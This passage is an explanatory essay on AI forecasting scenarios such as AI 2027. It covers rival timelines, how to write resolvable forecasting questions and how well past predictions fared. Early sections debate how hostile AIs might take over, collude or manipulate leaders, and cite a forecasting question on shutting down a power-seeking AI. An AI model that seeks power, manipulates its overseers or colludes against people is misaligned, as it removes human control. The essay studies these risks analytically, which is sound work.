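As a check, Davidson suggested that human experts draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences. If the AI missed a good one, its developers would have grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that this would work. He said outside experts could list the best ways for OpenAI to avoid gathering too much power and would find the company doing few or none of them, but people wouldn't agree that this proved bad intent. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, replied that OpenBrain's staff would have far more control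 over their AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would look different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted the defences built. He had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior staff.

They also disagreed about whether hostile AIs would stick together. Davidson thought people could offer one of them a deal to betray the others, backed by courts and contracts that the AIs couldn't use among themselves. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or could tell which AI was honest.

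Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, asked in the same thread why nobody had already built an AI that talks people out of delusions caused by chatbots. Buterin's argument shows that defenders could build what they need, but Yudkowsky's question was whether they would. Anyone writing a timeline therefore has to specify who pays for the filters and when they start.

Buterin's argument depends on a second-strongest AI that the leader doesn't control. An open-weight model could fill that role, because the leader can't buy up or switch off a model that thousands of people have copied. Kokotajlo agreed with Buterin that hostility to open source becomes riskier if defence matters this much. The open model would still have to be trustworthy, and somebody would need enough chips and factories to put its designs to use.

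### Kokotajlo's template

A counter-scenario is a rival timeline that a critic writes from a chosen branch point of an existing scenario. Kokotajlo proposed a format for Buterin's, which he called "AI 2027: Vitalik Version":

- one page on defences and other preparations that people could start now and that quietly gather momentum;
- one page on the branch point;
- one to three pages on what happens next, up to about 2035, including why the hostile AIs can't take over.

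He predicted that Buterin would get stuck. For example, the story might need an independent AI that warns leaders when a more powerful one is manipulating them. But nobody could build it until 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever tried. A critic who writes a timeline has to show someone building such tools by a certain month, while in an essay it's enough to say that they will exist.

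However, the format favours the original timeline, because a critic who branches off in 2028 accepts everything that happens before then, including how fast AI improves and how few companies are left. Buterin doesn't expect progress to be that fast, and Kokotajlo himself agreed that slower progress would leave more time for defence. If the disagreement is about 2026, the branch should start there.

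The project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A writer called Shanzson took up the challenge to Buterin and published *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, a version inspired by him. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explores a world closer to the one Demski thought Buterin needed. In this scenario, OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American rivals, though China is still more than six months behind and still steals the weights.

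### A five-step branch

The branch below starts where Kokotajlo's concession to Dickson left off, with an open equivalent of Agent-2 in 2028. It takes place in the slowdown ending, where the strongest AIs obey their developers. The events are invented, and the objections are inferred from what each person wrote.

| Step | What happens | Who would object |
|---|---|---|
| 1. February 2028 | A small developer publishes the weights of a model as capable as Agent-2 | Kokotajlo: the risks are so obvious that this may never happen |
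| 2. March 2028 | Hosting companies offer it cheaply, and copies without safeguards spread | Neither side, probably |
| 3. Summer 2028 | Criminals use it for hacking, and one small group starts work on a virus | Kokotajlo: hardly any groups want to |
| 4. Autumn 2028 | The government searches for such groups with superintelligent AI but misses this one | Kokotajlo: the AI would find them |
| 5. Early 2029 | The group releases the virus, which spreads much less in cities with good air filters | Demski: defences designed by AI may not work. Davidson: a year is too short to install them |

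Step 2 needs to account for the model's size. In AI 2027, the weights of Agent-2 take up about three terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take about 38 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Unless the open equivalent were much smaller, the group in step 3 would have to rent the machines, and the police could investigate the rental.

Dickson would object if the writer changed step 4 so that the AI found everyone. He would ask who had given the AI access to the world's private messages, and why a search run by Americans would work in North Korea or Iran. Buterin would dislike the search even if it succeeded, because whoever controlled it, human or AI, could later use it against everyone else.

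Step 5 shows a problem with the starting date. A city that fits filters in 20 per cent of its buildings each year will have them in about a fifth of its buildings by early 2029 if it starts when the model comes out, and in three-fifths if it starts in early 2026. The most important decision for defence therefore comes two years before the branch point, which is why Kokotajlo's template begins with what people could do now.

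Assigning a probability to each step shows how much that step contributes to the disagreement. These probabilities are also invented, and neither man has endorsed them. Each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | A view like Kokotajlo's | A view like Dickson's |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes the model | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Copies without safeguards spread | 90 per cent | 95 per cent |
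| A group tries to make a virus | 20 per cent | 50 per cent |
| The search misses the group | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| All four | 0.9 per cent | 21 per cent |

The totals differ by a factor of about 24. The search accounts for a factor of 5, the number of willing groups for 2.5, and the model's publication for only 1.8, though much of the public argument about open weights is about publication. With these numbers, the two sides could agree completely on whether someone will publish the model and still disagree widely about the risk.

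Both figures for step 4 are guesses, because no superintelligent AI has ever looked for a terrorist. Writing the branch doesn't show how good the search would be, and a more vivid description would only make one guess feel more convincing. There is evidence about the number of willing groups, however, because police and intelligence records from the past twenty years contain information about who wanted a biological weapon and what stopped them. Kokotajlo has already said roughly how many such groups it would take to worry him.

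## Turning the story into questions that events can answer

Even a timeline with clear dates can leave readers arguing about whether its events have happened. In Open Frontier, the Government Office for Science writes that the gap between open and closed systems has "narrowed significantly" by 2030. A believer and a sceptic could look at the same models in 2030 and both claim to be right.

Forecasters avoid arguments over whether a prediction came true by writing resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question. Complete criteria specify a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source, and what happens if the source disappears. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, teaches beginners by turning a vague warning about a recession into a 60 per cent chance that the United States enters one in the next 12 months. The new version is much better, but it still doesn't name a source, and different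 sources can give different answers. By the figures available at the time, American output fell for two quarters running in 2022, which many people call a recession, but the committee that dates American recessions never declared one.

### Three questions from one sentence

A question about whether the gap has "narrowed" needs to specify a starting point. Dickson's essay on AI 2027 cited an Epoch AI estimate that open models were about a year behind. Epoch later put the average lag since 2023 at three months, and the lag in early 2026 at four or six months, depending on the test. By the time the Government Office for Science published its scenario, the gap had already halved if the starting point was a year, but had grown if it was three months.

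The questions below start from early 2026, when open models were six months and 8 points behind on the stricter reading of Epoch's index. In these questions, "significantly" means by about half.

| | Time | Score | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Days since a closed model first outscored the best open-weight model | Points between the best closed model and the best open-weight one | Months by which the best open-weight model trails closed ones on cyber tests |
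| Yes if | 92 or fewer | 4 or fewer | 3 or fewer |
| Date | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 | 31 December 2028 |
| Source | Epoch Capabilities Index, central estimates | Epoch Capabilities Index, central estimates | AISI's latest comparison from 2028, upper end of any range |
| If the source stops | Use the Artificial Analysis index | Use Epoch's last table if it dates from 2028; otherwise void | Use CAISI's comparison; failing that, three people named in advance decide |

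At 15 points a year, 92 days of progress is just under 4 points, so the time and score questions would usually get the same answer. The answers could differ if progress changed speed. If the frontier moved half as fast, open models could be within 4 points of it and still be more than six months behind. A Yes on score with a No on time would therefore suggest that the frontier had slowed, not that open developers were catching up faster. The hacking question is included because the other two rely heavily on public benchmarks, which developers can tune their models to pass.

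Small choices in wording can change the answer. With a threshold of five months, Epoch's data for early 2026 would have led to a Yes if near-ties counted as catching up and a No if they didn't. The fallbacks differ because a lag in days means roughly the same thing on any good index, but 4 points on one index could be 10 on another.

*AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list of proposed questions, suggests setting up a "resolution council" of people who decide the answer when no published source can settle it. One question is how long it will take, after someone creates an AI that could automate 65 per cent of today's labour, for an equally capable model to become available free. No statistical office will publish that number. A council would make such questions usable, but forecasters would partly have to predict what the judges will think.

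In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2024) asked readers to answer a set of questions, including one very like the question on time. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* reproduces it for people to bet on with play money. The answer, for 2030, is the release date of the best open model minus the release date of the earliest closed model with an equal or higher average score on "a diverse range of benchmarks".

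That rule is far better than "narrowed significantly", but a judge would have to choose the benchmarks. It can also give an out-of-date answer. If the best open model in 2030 had come out in 2028, two months behind, and nobody had published a better one since, the rule would still give a delay of two months. Even Carlini's own estimate didn't match his rule. He put the delay between GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 405B at about two years, but the rule counts from public release, which gives only 16 months (March 2023 to July 2024). Bettors estimated a delay of 21.6 months for 2030, but there was too little betting to take that figure seriously.

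### How questions go wrong

Any benchmark with a maximum score stops being informative as models approach that score. Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, to reach about 91 per cent before 2027. On a test like that, open models will soon score within a few points of closed ones, even if closed models keep extending their lead at everything else. The Open Frontier scenario would then seem to be coming true because scores on the test could not rise much further. Epoch's index combines many tests, so it should stay informative for longer, but someone still has to keep adding harder ones.

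An event can also satisfy the wording of a question but miss its point. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* is about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2024, the median forecast from its 281 forecasters was July 2026. Because the Olympiad gives medals to school pupils, the rules for such a question have to specify whether a model that solves the same problems afterwards counts, who marks its work and how long it may take.

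The time question in the table has this kind of loophole, because the answer could become Yes if closed developers didn't release their best models. One remedy is to void the question unless at least three closed developers have released a new leading model in the previous six months.

The reverse also happens. Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* asks when the public will be able to download models trained with at least 10 times as much computation as GPT-4. Like the Centre for Future Generations' definition, it measures computation rather than capability, so an open model trained with as little computation as Kimi K2.5 could reach the frontier without affecting the answer.

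Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety work, found other weak measures of AI progress when it reviewed a forecasting tournament on the subject. One question was about a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations, not AI. Another was about the number of new research papers over about six months, which may depend more on conference deadlines than on the field's growth. Metaculus's forecasts there only narrowly beat chance, despite the prize money.

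Many otherwise good questions resolve too late. Forecasters on Metaculus have given a 35 per cent chance that a universal basic income will exist five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. In June 2026 the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033, so the answer might come in 2038. A British department setting its budget in 2027 can't use that answer, and it can't do much with one that comes at the end of 2028 either.

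The simplest remedy is to ask the same question for every year. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) did this on Metaculus with *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, for several years between 2024 and 2028. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. As late as December 2024, forecasters seem to have given the 2025 question only a 15 per cent chance of Yes. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a strong model on 26 December, which may explain the surprise. Metaculus then annulled the 2026 question, so forecasts for that year will not be scored.

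Even a question with an exact date can be hard to settle if its terms are vague. In *Prediction*, Dborin announced that a frontier open-source model would come out on 3 December 2026. If the best open model on that day were three months behind closed ones, most people would call the prediction wrong, but someone who counts three months behind as "frontier" could defend it.

### What makes an indicator useful

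An indicator is an observable quantity whose value is more likely in one scenario than in another. Being easy to measure isn't enough.

Suppose an official thinks that either Open Frontier or Slow Burn will come true, with a probability of 0.3 for Open Frontier and 0.7 for Slow Burn. The indicator is a Yes to the time question, meaning a lag of 92 days or less. The official judges that this would happen with a probability of 0.7 in Open Frontier and 0.2 in Slow Burn. All these numbers are invented. If the answer is Yes, Bayes' rule gives

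P(Open Frontier given Yes) = (0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.21 ÷ 0.35 = 0.6.

If the answer is No, the two likelihoods become 0.3 and 0.8:

P(Open Frontier given No) = (0.3 × 0.3) ÷ (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.09 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.14.

So a Yes would double the probability of Open Frontier and a No would more than halve it.

Both scenarios have a stock market correction in 2028, so the official might give a crash that year a probability of 0.8 in each. After a crash, the probability of Open Frontier would be 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.3, the same as before. The official therefore couldn't use a crash to tell which scenario was happening, even though it would be the most dramatic event in either story and newspapers would probably write that the scenario had come true. The score question has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because progress slows in both scenarios.

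The result depends on the likelihoods at least as much as on the event. If the official thought a short lag was fairly likely in Slow Burn too, say 0.5 instead of 0.2, a Yes would raise Open Frontier only from 0.3 to 0.375. The official should write down the likelihoods before the answer arrives, because afterwards anyone attached to Slow Burn can say they expected a short lag all along.

People also tend to state such numbers too confidently. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) found that readers answering his questions gave 90 per cent confidence intervals so narrow that at most half could turn out to be right. An overconfident official who wrote 0.95 and 0.05 would raise their probability from 0.3 to 0.89 after a single Yes.

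Two scenarios never cover every possibility, so it is sensible to keep some probability for "neither". The official might give 0.3 to Open Frontier, 0.5 to Slow Burn and 0.2 to neither, and think a short lag has a 0.6 chance if neither scenario holds. A Yes would then make the probability of Open Frontier 0.49.

A forecasting question can be well written without being useful for testing scenarios. In June 2026, 11 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 6 per cent chance that employment in American finance and professional services would fall by more than 1 per cent in a single month before 2030. The quantity, threshold and deadline are clear. But if those industries cut half a per cent of their jobs every month for a year, they would lose nearly 6 per cent of them and the answer would still be No. A No is therefore compatible with almost any scenario short of a collapse.

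Another question is whether the two largest AI companies will have combined annualised revenue of more than $1 trillion in 2030. Nine forecasters put the chance at 70 per cent. The answer should distinguish Open Frontier, where businesses abandon expensive closed models, from a scenario such as Take-Off. But the question resolves in 2030, too late to be useful, because by then the official will be able to tell which scenario has happened without an indicator.

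### Asking experts what would change their minds

Officials who invent their own indicators will miss some. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a more systematic method that the Forecasting Research Institute tried between May 2022 and October 2023. The institute applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, with AI as a proximate cause. The method would work for other long-range questions.

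The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that they thought were at least 10 per cent likely and would change their estimate a good deal. Anyone who produced one of the most valuable questions would earn $1,000. The answers form a conditional tree, in which each branch shows how the final probability changes if an event does or doesn't happen.

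Interviewees used phrases such as "major progress in interpretability". A separate team turned these into 75 questions with full resolution criteria. The team tried several wordings of each question and looked for cases where the answer would be Yes or No for the wrong reason. Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute answering each question. The researchers used these answers, along with rankings by stand-ins for the experts, to choose a short list for careful forecasting.

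McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. A question scores badly if no answer would change the forecaster's mind, or if the answer that would is very unlikely.

The calculation starts with a measure of uncertainty,

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

which is 1 when the probability *p* is one half and 0 when the matter is certain. Call the final outcome U and the indicator C. The share of the uncertainty about U that the question is expected to remove is

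1 − [P(C) × H(P(U given C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U given not C))] ÷ H(P(U)).

For the official above, uncertainty starts at H(0.3) = 0.881. A Yes, which has a probability of 0.35, would change it to H(0.6) = 0.971, and a No would reduce it to 0.580. The weighted average is 0.717, so the time question would remove about 19 per cent of the official's uncertainty. A Yes would leave the official less sure, because 0.6 is closer to 0.5 than 0.3 is, but the question is still worth asking because the official would learn a lot from a No.

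The real scores were mostly much lower. The table shows the share of uncertainty that some of the questions would remove, averaged over each group.

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response doesn't reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
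| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and affordable | 2030 | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Spending on AI is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

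The superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction at 0.25 per cent, found questions about actual harm most informative. The experts, who put it at about 17 per cent, gave more weight to questions about capabilities and alignment. Of the questions for 2030, both groups gave the top rank to whether AI would stop people from voting, travelling or using their money.

McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold. The superforecasters judged the interview questions for 2030 to be nine times as informative as the popular ones, on average. The later interview questions were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The popular questions probably did badly because people pick them for being interesting, not because the answers would change a forecast about 2100.

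The ranking within the list is much less reliable. One superforecaster saw only a 0.5 per cent chance of AI stopping large numbers of people from voting or using their money, but would raise their estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1 to 10 per cent if it happened. For that person the question removed 25 per cent of the uncertainty, compared with an average of about half a per cent for the other seven. No difference between any two questions was statistically significant, and a question the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of their preliminary ranking came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

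The scores also measure only what forecasters expect to learn, so a forecaster with a bad theory will find the wrong questions informative. When the first questions resolve in 2030, McCaslin and colleagues want to check whether people change their minds as expected. Some forecasters have already changed their minds for other reasons, including one superforecaster whose estimate rose from 1 to 4.2 per cent between July 2023 and spring 2024, before any of the questions had an answer.

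The researchers also calculated how much each question should reduce the disagreement between two people, so the method suits disputes such as the one between Dickson and Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's ten groups eager to build a super-virus would make a good subject for a question, though someone would still need to define "eager" and find a source for the count.

### Two attempts to attach questions to scenarios

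In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a two-day workshop with about 20 AI experts, policy experts and professional forecasters. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in whether companies and countries cooperate and in how fast AI takes off, which affects whether one developer or many lead. The participants listed developments that would push the world towards each scenario, ranked them, and matched the top twenty or so with possible actions by the American government or the leading companies. They then made forecasts about those actions and their effects.

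Participants gave median probabilities of 51 or 68 per cent, depending on the policy on AI hardware controls, that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030. Only five or six people forecast each question on average, and Metaculus warns that the forecasts have "low to moderate resilience", so a little new information could change them substantially.

The workshop's definitions vary in quality. A developer was at the forefront if its training run used at least a tenth of the computation behind the first transformative AI, and someone could estimate that. A "moderate catastrophe" was a disaster that led a head of state or senior minister of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Ministers often do that, so this definition could exclude a serious cyberattack that governments hushed up even if it included a modest one that a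 British minister called worrying.

The participants also wrote short stories containing conditions that would have made good questions. In one, an international pause on AI follows a campaign of automated blackmail by terrorists in 2026, and China stays at least five years behind throughout. Asking at the end of each year how far China lagged would have shown well before 2026 that events were not following that story.

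The second attempt accompanied AI Pathways, the two hopeful scenarios for 2035. The Foresight Institute worked with Metaculus to publish questions about key milestones in each. It offered $5,000 for the eight people who wrote the best comments, rather than for the most accurate forecasts. The competition ended in November 2025, but the Foresight Institute has left the questions open for forecasts until 2030.

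Paying for comments makes it possible to reward forecasters in 2025, before anyone can measure their accuracy on questions that resolve years later. Comments can also expose a badly worded question while there is still time to fix it. But judges may prefer a fluent argument to a correct one. The payments also ended years before the last questions will resolve, so a forecaster who changes their mind in 2028 has little reason to say so.

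A missed milestone from a hopeful scenario can also be hard to interpret. If fewer than 30 per cent of a country's schools have good air filters by 2030, the filters may have proved too expensive, or nobody may have tried. Each such milestone should therefore come with a second question about effort, such as whether the government spent at least a stated sum on filters by 2028. Missing the milestone despite that spending would count against the scenario's reasoning, whereas missing it without the spending would only show that the country had chosen something else.

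### Question clusters

No single question can stand for a whole scenario, so *A Better Crystal Ball* (J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, Foreign Affairs, 2020) proposes using clusters of questions. Planners first write several scenarios, which keeps them from fixing on one future. They then look for early signs of each scenario and turn those signs into questions that will resolve soon. Forecasters answer the questions, and the pattern of forecasts and results suggests which scenario the world is moving towards.

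A small cluster of questions for telling Open Frontier from Slow Burn might look like this. The probabilities are again invented, and the questions all resolve at the end of 2027.

| Question | Probability in Open Frontier | Probability in Slow Burn |
|---|---|---|
| Is the open-weight lag 92 days or less? | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Do at least 35 per cent of American businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau? | 0.6 | 0.3 |
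| Has AISI or CAISI blamed a serious cyberattack on a modified open-weight model? | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Odds make it easy to combine the answers. The official's starting odds on Open Frontier are 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.43. A Yes to the first question multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.2 = 3.5, and a Yes to either of the others multiplies them by 2. Three Yeses bring the odds to 6, which is a probability of 0.86. If only the first answer is Yes, the two Nos nearly cancel it out, and the probability rises only to 0.33.

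The official can update the scenario probabilities before the end of 2027 by using forecasts. If forecasters today give the first question a 50 per cent chance of a Yes, compared with the 35 per cent implied by the official's own numbers, the probability of Open Frontier is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.14, or about 0.37. If the forecasters' figure were 90 per cent, the official should also reconsider whether a short lag was so unlikely in Slow Burn.

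Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that the answers are independent within each scenario, which may be wrong. A single excellent open model could shorten the lag, attract businesses and give criminals a better tool in the same month. Counting its effects as three independent pieces of evidence would make the official far too confident. The time and score questions overlap even more, so a cluster should rarely include both at full weight.

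### What a conditional forecast can't settle

Officials usually want to know what a policy would do, which a conditional forecast does not necessarily show. Metaculus' *EU Regulations on Foundation Models?* invites forecasters to estimate the probability of a frontier open-source model in 2028 if the EU regulates such models and if it does not. If they answered 18 per cent with regulation and 42 per cent without it, regulation would appear to hold open models back.

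The same numbers can arise even if regulation has no effect on open models. Suppose closed models are equally likely to race ahead or slow down. If they race ahead, the EU is alarmed and regulates 80 per cent of the time, and open models reach the frontier 10 per cent of the time whether or not it regulates. If they slow down, the EU regulates 20 per cent of the time, and open models reach the frontier 50 per cent of the time, again whether or not it regulates. Because regulation is more likely when closed models have raced ahead, the chance of a frontier open model is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18 per cent with regulation, and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 42 per cent without it.

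McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the links in their trees to be causal. An event can give early warning of an outcome without causing it, as a smoke alarm does for a fire. But a minister can't prevent the outcome by stopping an event that only signals it.

The other limit is that only one forecast in each pair can be scored. If the EU regulates, nobody will learn what would have happened otherwise, so the platform cancels the forecasts that assumed no regulation. When a condition has a 5 per cent chance of occurring, the forecasts that depend on it will probably be cancelled, so forecasters may put little effort into them. Unlikely conditions, such as a ban on publishing weights or an invasion of Taiwan, are often the ones planners most want to ask about.

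Even when a forecast's condition is met, a single outcome is little evidence of the forecasters' skill. Having more than ten developers at the forefront in 2030 would be only a third more likely if the true probability were 68 per cent than if it were 51 per cent, so seeing it happen would do little to show which figure was right. Testing whether forecasters are good at conditional forecasts would require asking them many small questions whose conditions often occur, for example about a rule that some American states adopt and others reject.

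## How past scenarios have fared, and how detail misleads

AI 2027 made enough dated, numerical predictions for anyone to check its first year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, did so in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). They found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions, such as AI agents that impress in demonstrations but often bungle real tasks, were on schedule.

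### What "65 per cent of the pace" means

A pace of 100 per cent means events are happening as fast as they do in the scenario. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's reached that level in about October. It took around six months instead of two, so the pace was roughly a third of the scenario's.

Pace can also be measured as the share of a predicted change that actually occurred. AI 2027 expected scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or about a fifth of the predicted rise. Other predictions did much better. For example, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion.

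The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the parts.

| Method | Pace |
|---|---|
| Average the categories, such as benchmarks and revenue | 58 to 66 per cent |
| Mean of all 15 predictions | 75 per cent |
| Median of all 15 predictions | 84 per cent |

Computing power grew mostly on schedule, and it accounts for seven of the 15 predictions, so counting every prediction equally gives it nearly half the weight. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average across categories because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips it uses. To their credit, that method also made their scenario look worst.

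Dividing a scenario's waiting time by the pace gives a revised waiting time, and so a new date. In AI 2027, AI research takes off during 2027, starting 21 months after the scenario's publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the take-off would start in late 2027 and, by the same calculation, end in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

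In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent and used 75 per cent in its calculations. But it also dropped the oldest predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where AI 2027 had done badly. Dropping a slow measure raises the average even if progress hasn't sped up. For example, five hypothetical measures with paces of 20, 60, 70, 80 and 95 per cent average 65 per cent, but without the slowest they average 76 per cent. The estimate's rise from 65 to 75 per cent is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up.

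### What self-grading leaves open

Authors who grade their own scenario decide which predictions count, which data to use and how close is close enough. In AI 2027, the best Chinese models are about six months behind OpenBrain's in mid-2026. One version of the August article puts the real gap at seven months and another puts it at four, yet both call the prediction "basically right". That may be fair, but a prediction that passes at either figure isn't a very strict test.

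The biggest miss in the August grading was public salience, or how much attention the public pays to AI. A reader pointed out that public attention doesn't affect the pace of AI progress, and one author agreed that they perhaps should have left it out of the estimate of pace. The reason is good, but dropping the worst result after seeing it would make any scenario look better. Scenario writers should therefore decide which predictions measure the pace of progress before the results come in.

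AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, so that speed-up is the most important measure to check, but it is also among the hardest to observe. Lifland and Kokotajlo rated it well behind schedule, explaining that they now think AI helped less in early 2025 than they believed at the time, which lowers the starting point of the whole trend. The evidence conflicts. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use early-2025 AI tools, but technical staff at Anthropic later gave a median estimate that AI doubled their coding speed.

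Some claims can't be graded yet. A commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's article noted that nobody can grade a claim like "the model was aligned" until something goes wrong. The first two years of AI 2027 mostly extend existing trends, so even a perfect score for 2025 would provide little evidence about whether progress will explode in 2027, as the scenario describes. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to say confidently whether a take-off will begin the following year.

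### Grades from outside

At least two outsiders have checked AI 2027's predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027* concluded in October 2025 that the predictions for August had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". Commenters replied that the predictions were only about four months old in August, so a one-month delay already meant progress was 20 to 25 per cent slower than predicted.

They also argued about the scores. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that Anthropic's model Opus 4.1 scored 80 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, while Lifland and Kokotajlo report 74.5 per cent. Developers can raise such scores by letting a model attempt each problem several times and pick its best answer. AI 2027 hadn't specified whether scores raised this way would count, and commenters disagreed about whether they should.

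The larger check, *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), follows 53 predictions and was made by someone with no connection to the project. By April 2026 it rated 27 predictions (51 per cent) as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind, and 22 as either emerging or not yet testable. Leaving out those 22 would raise the success rate to 87 per cent. Yet the accompanying text says that most of the capability predictions are running behind, which is hard to reconcile with only four being rated as behind. AI agents gather the evidence and draft the updates, and the tracker's author approves each change of status.

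According to the tracker, risks were also arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. In AI 2027, a model becomes outstanding at hacking in early 2027, but Mythos Preview was already finding thousands of unknown software flaws about a year earlier. A single figure for pace hides this, so someone who used 65 per cent to postpone every event in the scenario would have prepared for cyberattacks far too late.

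A scenario's score also needs to be compared with other forecasts. Forecasters in a separate survey expected the best SWE-bench score to reach 88 per cent by the end of 2025, but it reached only 81 per cent, so AI 2027 wasn't the only forecast that was too high. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenues by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. However, someone who thinks benchmarks measure the wrong things can expect rapid progress on them and still expect human-level AI to take decades.

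### Why the dates tend to be too early

Commenters on *Checking in on AI-2027* identified a problem with writing a scenario by repeatedly asking what will most likely happen next. Each step can run late by much more than it can finish early, because it can't take less than zero time.

Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with a 20 per cent chance of taking one month, a 50 per cent chance of taking two and a 30 per cent chance of taking eight. The most likely time for each step is two months, so the writer allows ten months. But the chance that at least one step takes eight months is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, and any such delay makes the sequence late. On average, the sequence takes 18 months.

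One of AI 2027's authors replied that they hadn't picked the most likely event every time, because a history without surprises would look nothing like the real world. They had also tried to keep the whole course of events plausible. A writer can check a story's date by giving each step a range of possible durations, adding up many random draws, and comparing the median total with that date.

### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

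Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster owes a lot to *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 blog post that described the next five years of AI. It anticipated the spread of chatbots and models that write out their reasoning before answering. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then lists exceptions. The post predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that didn't happen.

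Both wrong dates were too late, but most of the misses in AI 2027 were too early, so no simple correction works for Kokotajlo's dates. Alexander also co-wrote AI 2027, so his review is not independent.

Selection is a bigger problem, because people remember the 2021 post for having done well. If a hundred people had each written a scenario with a 2 per cent chance of doing that well by luck, the chance of at least one success would have been 87 per cent. *What 2026 Looks Like* is still impressive, since few people in 2021 wrote anything so specific. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill, because people were watching it before anyone knew how it would turn out.

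### Revising instead of grading

The British Government Office for Science revised its 2023 scenarios for a 2026 edition without grading them. It largely kept the critical uncertainties but rewrote all the evidence behind them. It also moved constraints such as shortages of chips and data from the access factor to the capability factor, and renamed "safety" to "security".

These changes are sensible, but they make the two sets harder to compare. A chip shortage that would have affected a scenario's access score in 2023 now affects its capability score. The office also doesn't say which of its 2023 scenarios the world had moved towards by 2026, although it notes that capabilities, investment and geopolitics had all changed a lot. It could have added a page listing what each old scenario had implied for 2026 and what had happened. That would have helped officials judge how much to rely on the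 new set, without requiring any probabilities.

### The gap that was supposed to widen

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting artificial general intelligence by about 2027. Dickson's essay on AI 2027 quotes his prediction of "far more divergence" over the next couple of years between companies, between countries, and between closed and open models. He reasoned that the leading companies now made nearly all the important advances in algorithms and had stopped publishing them.

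Two years later, the lag on Epoch AI's index had hardly grown, and the lag on AISI's cyber tests had shrunk. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of Aschenbrenner's predictions and finds three on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one, about open models, clearly wrong. It also states what evidence would change each verdict.

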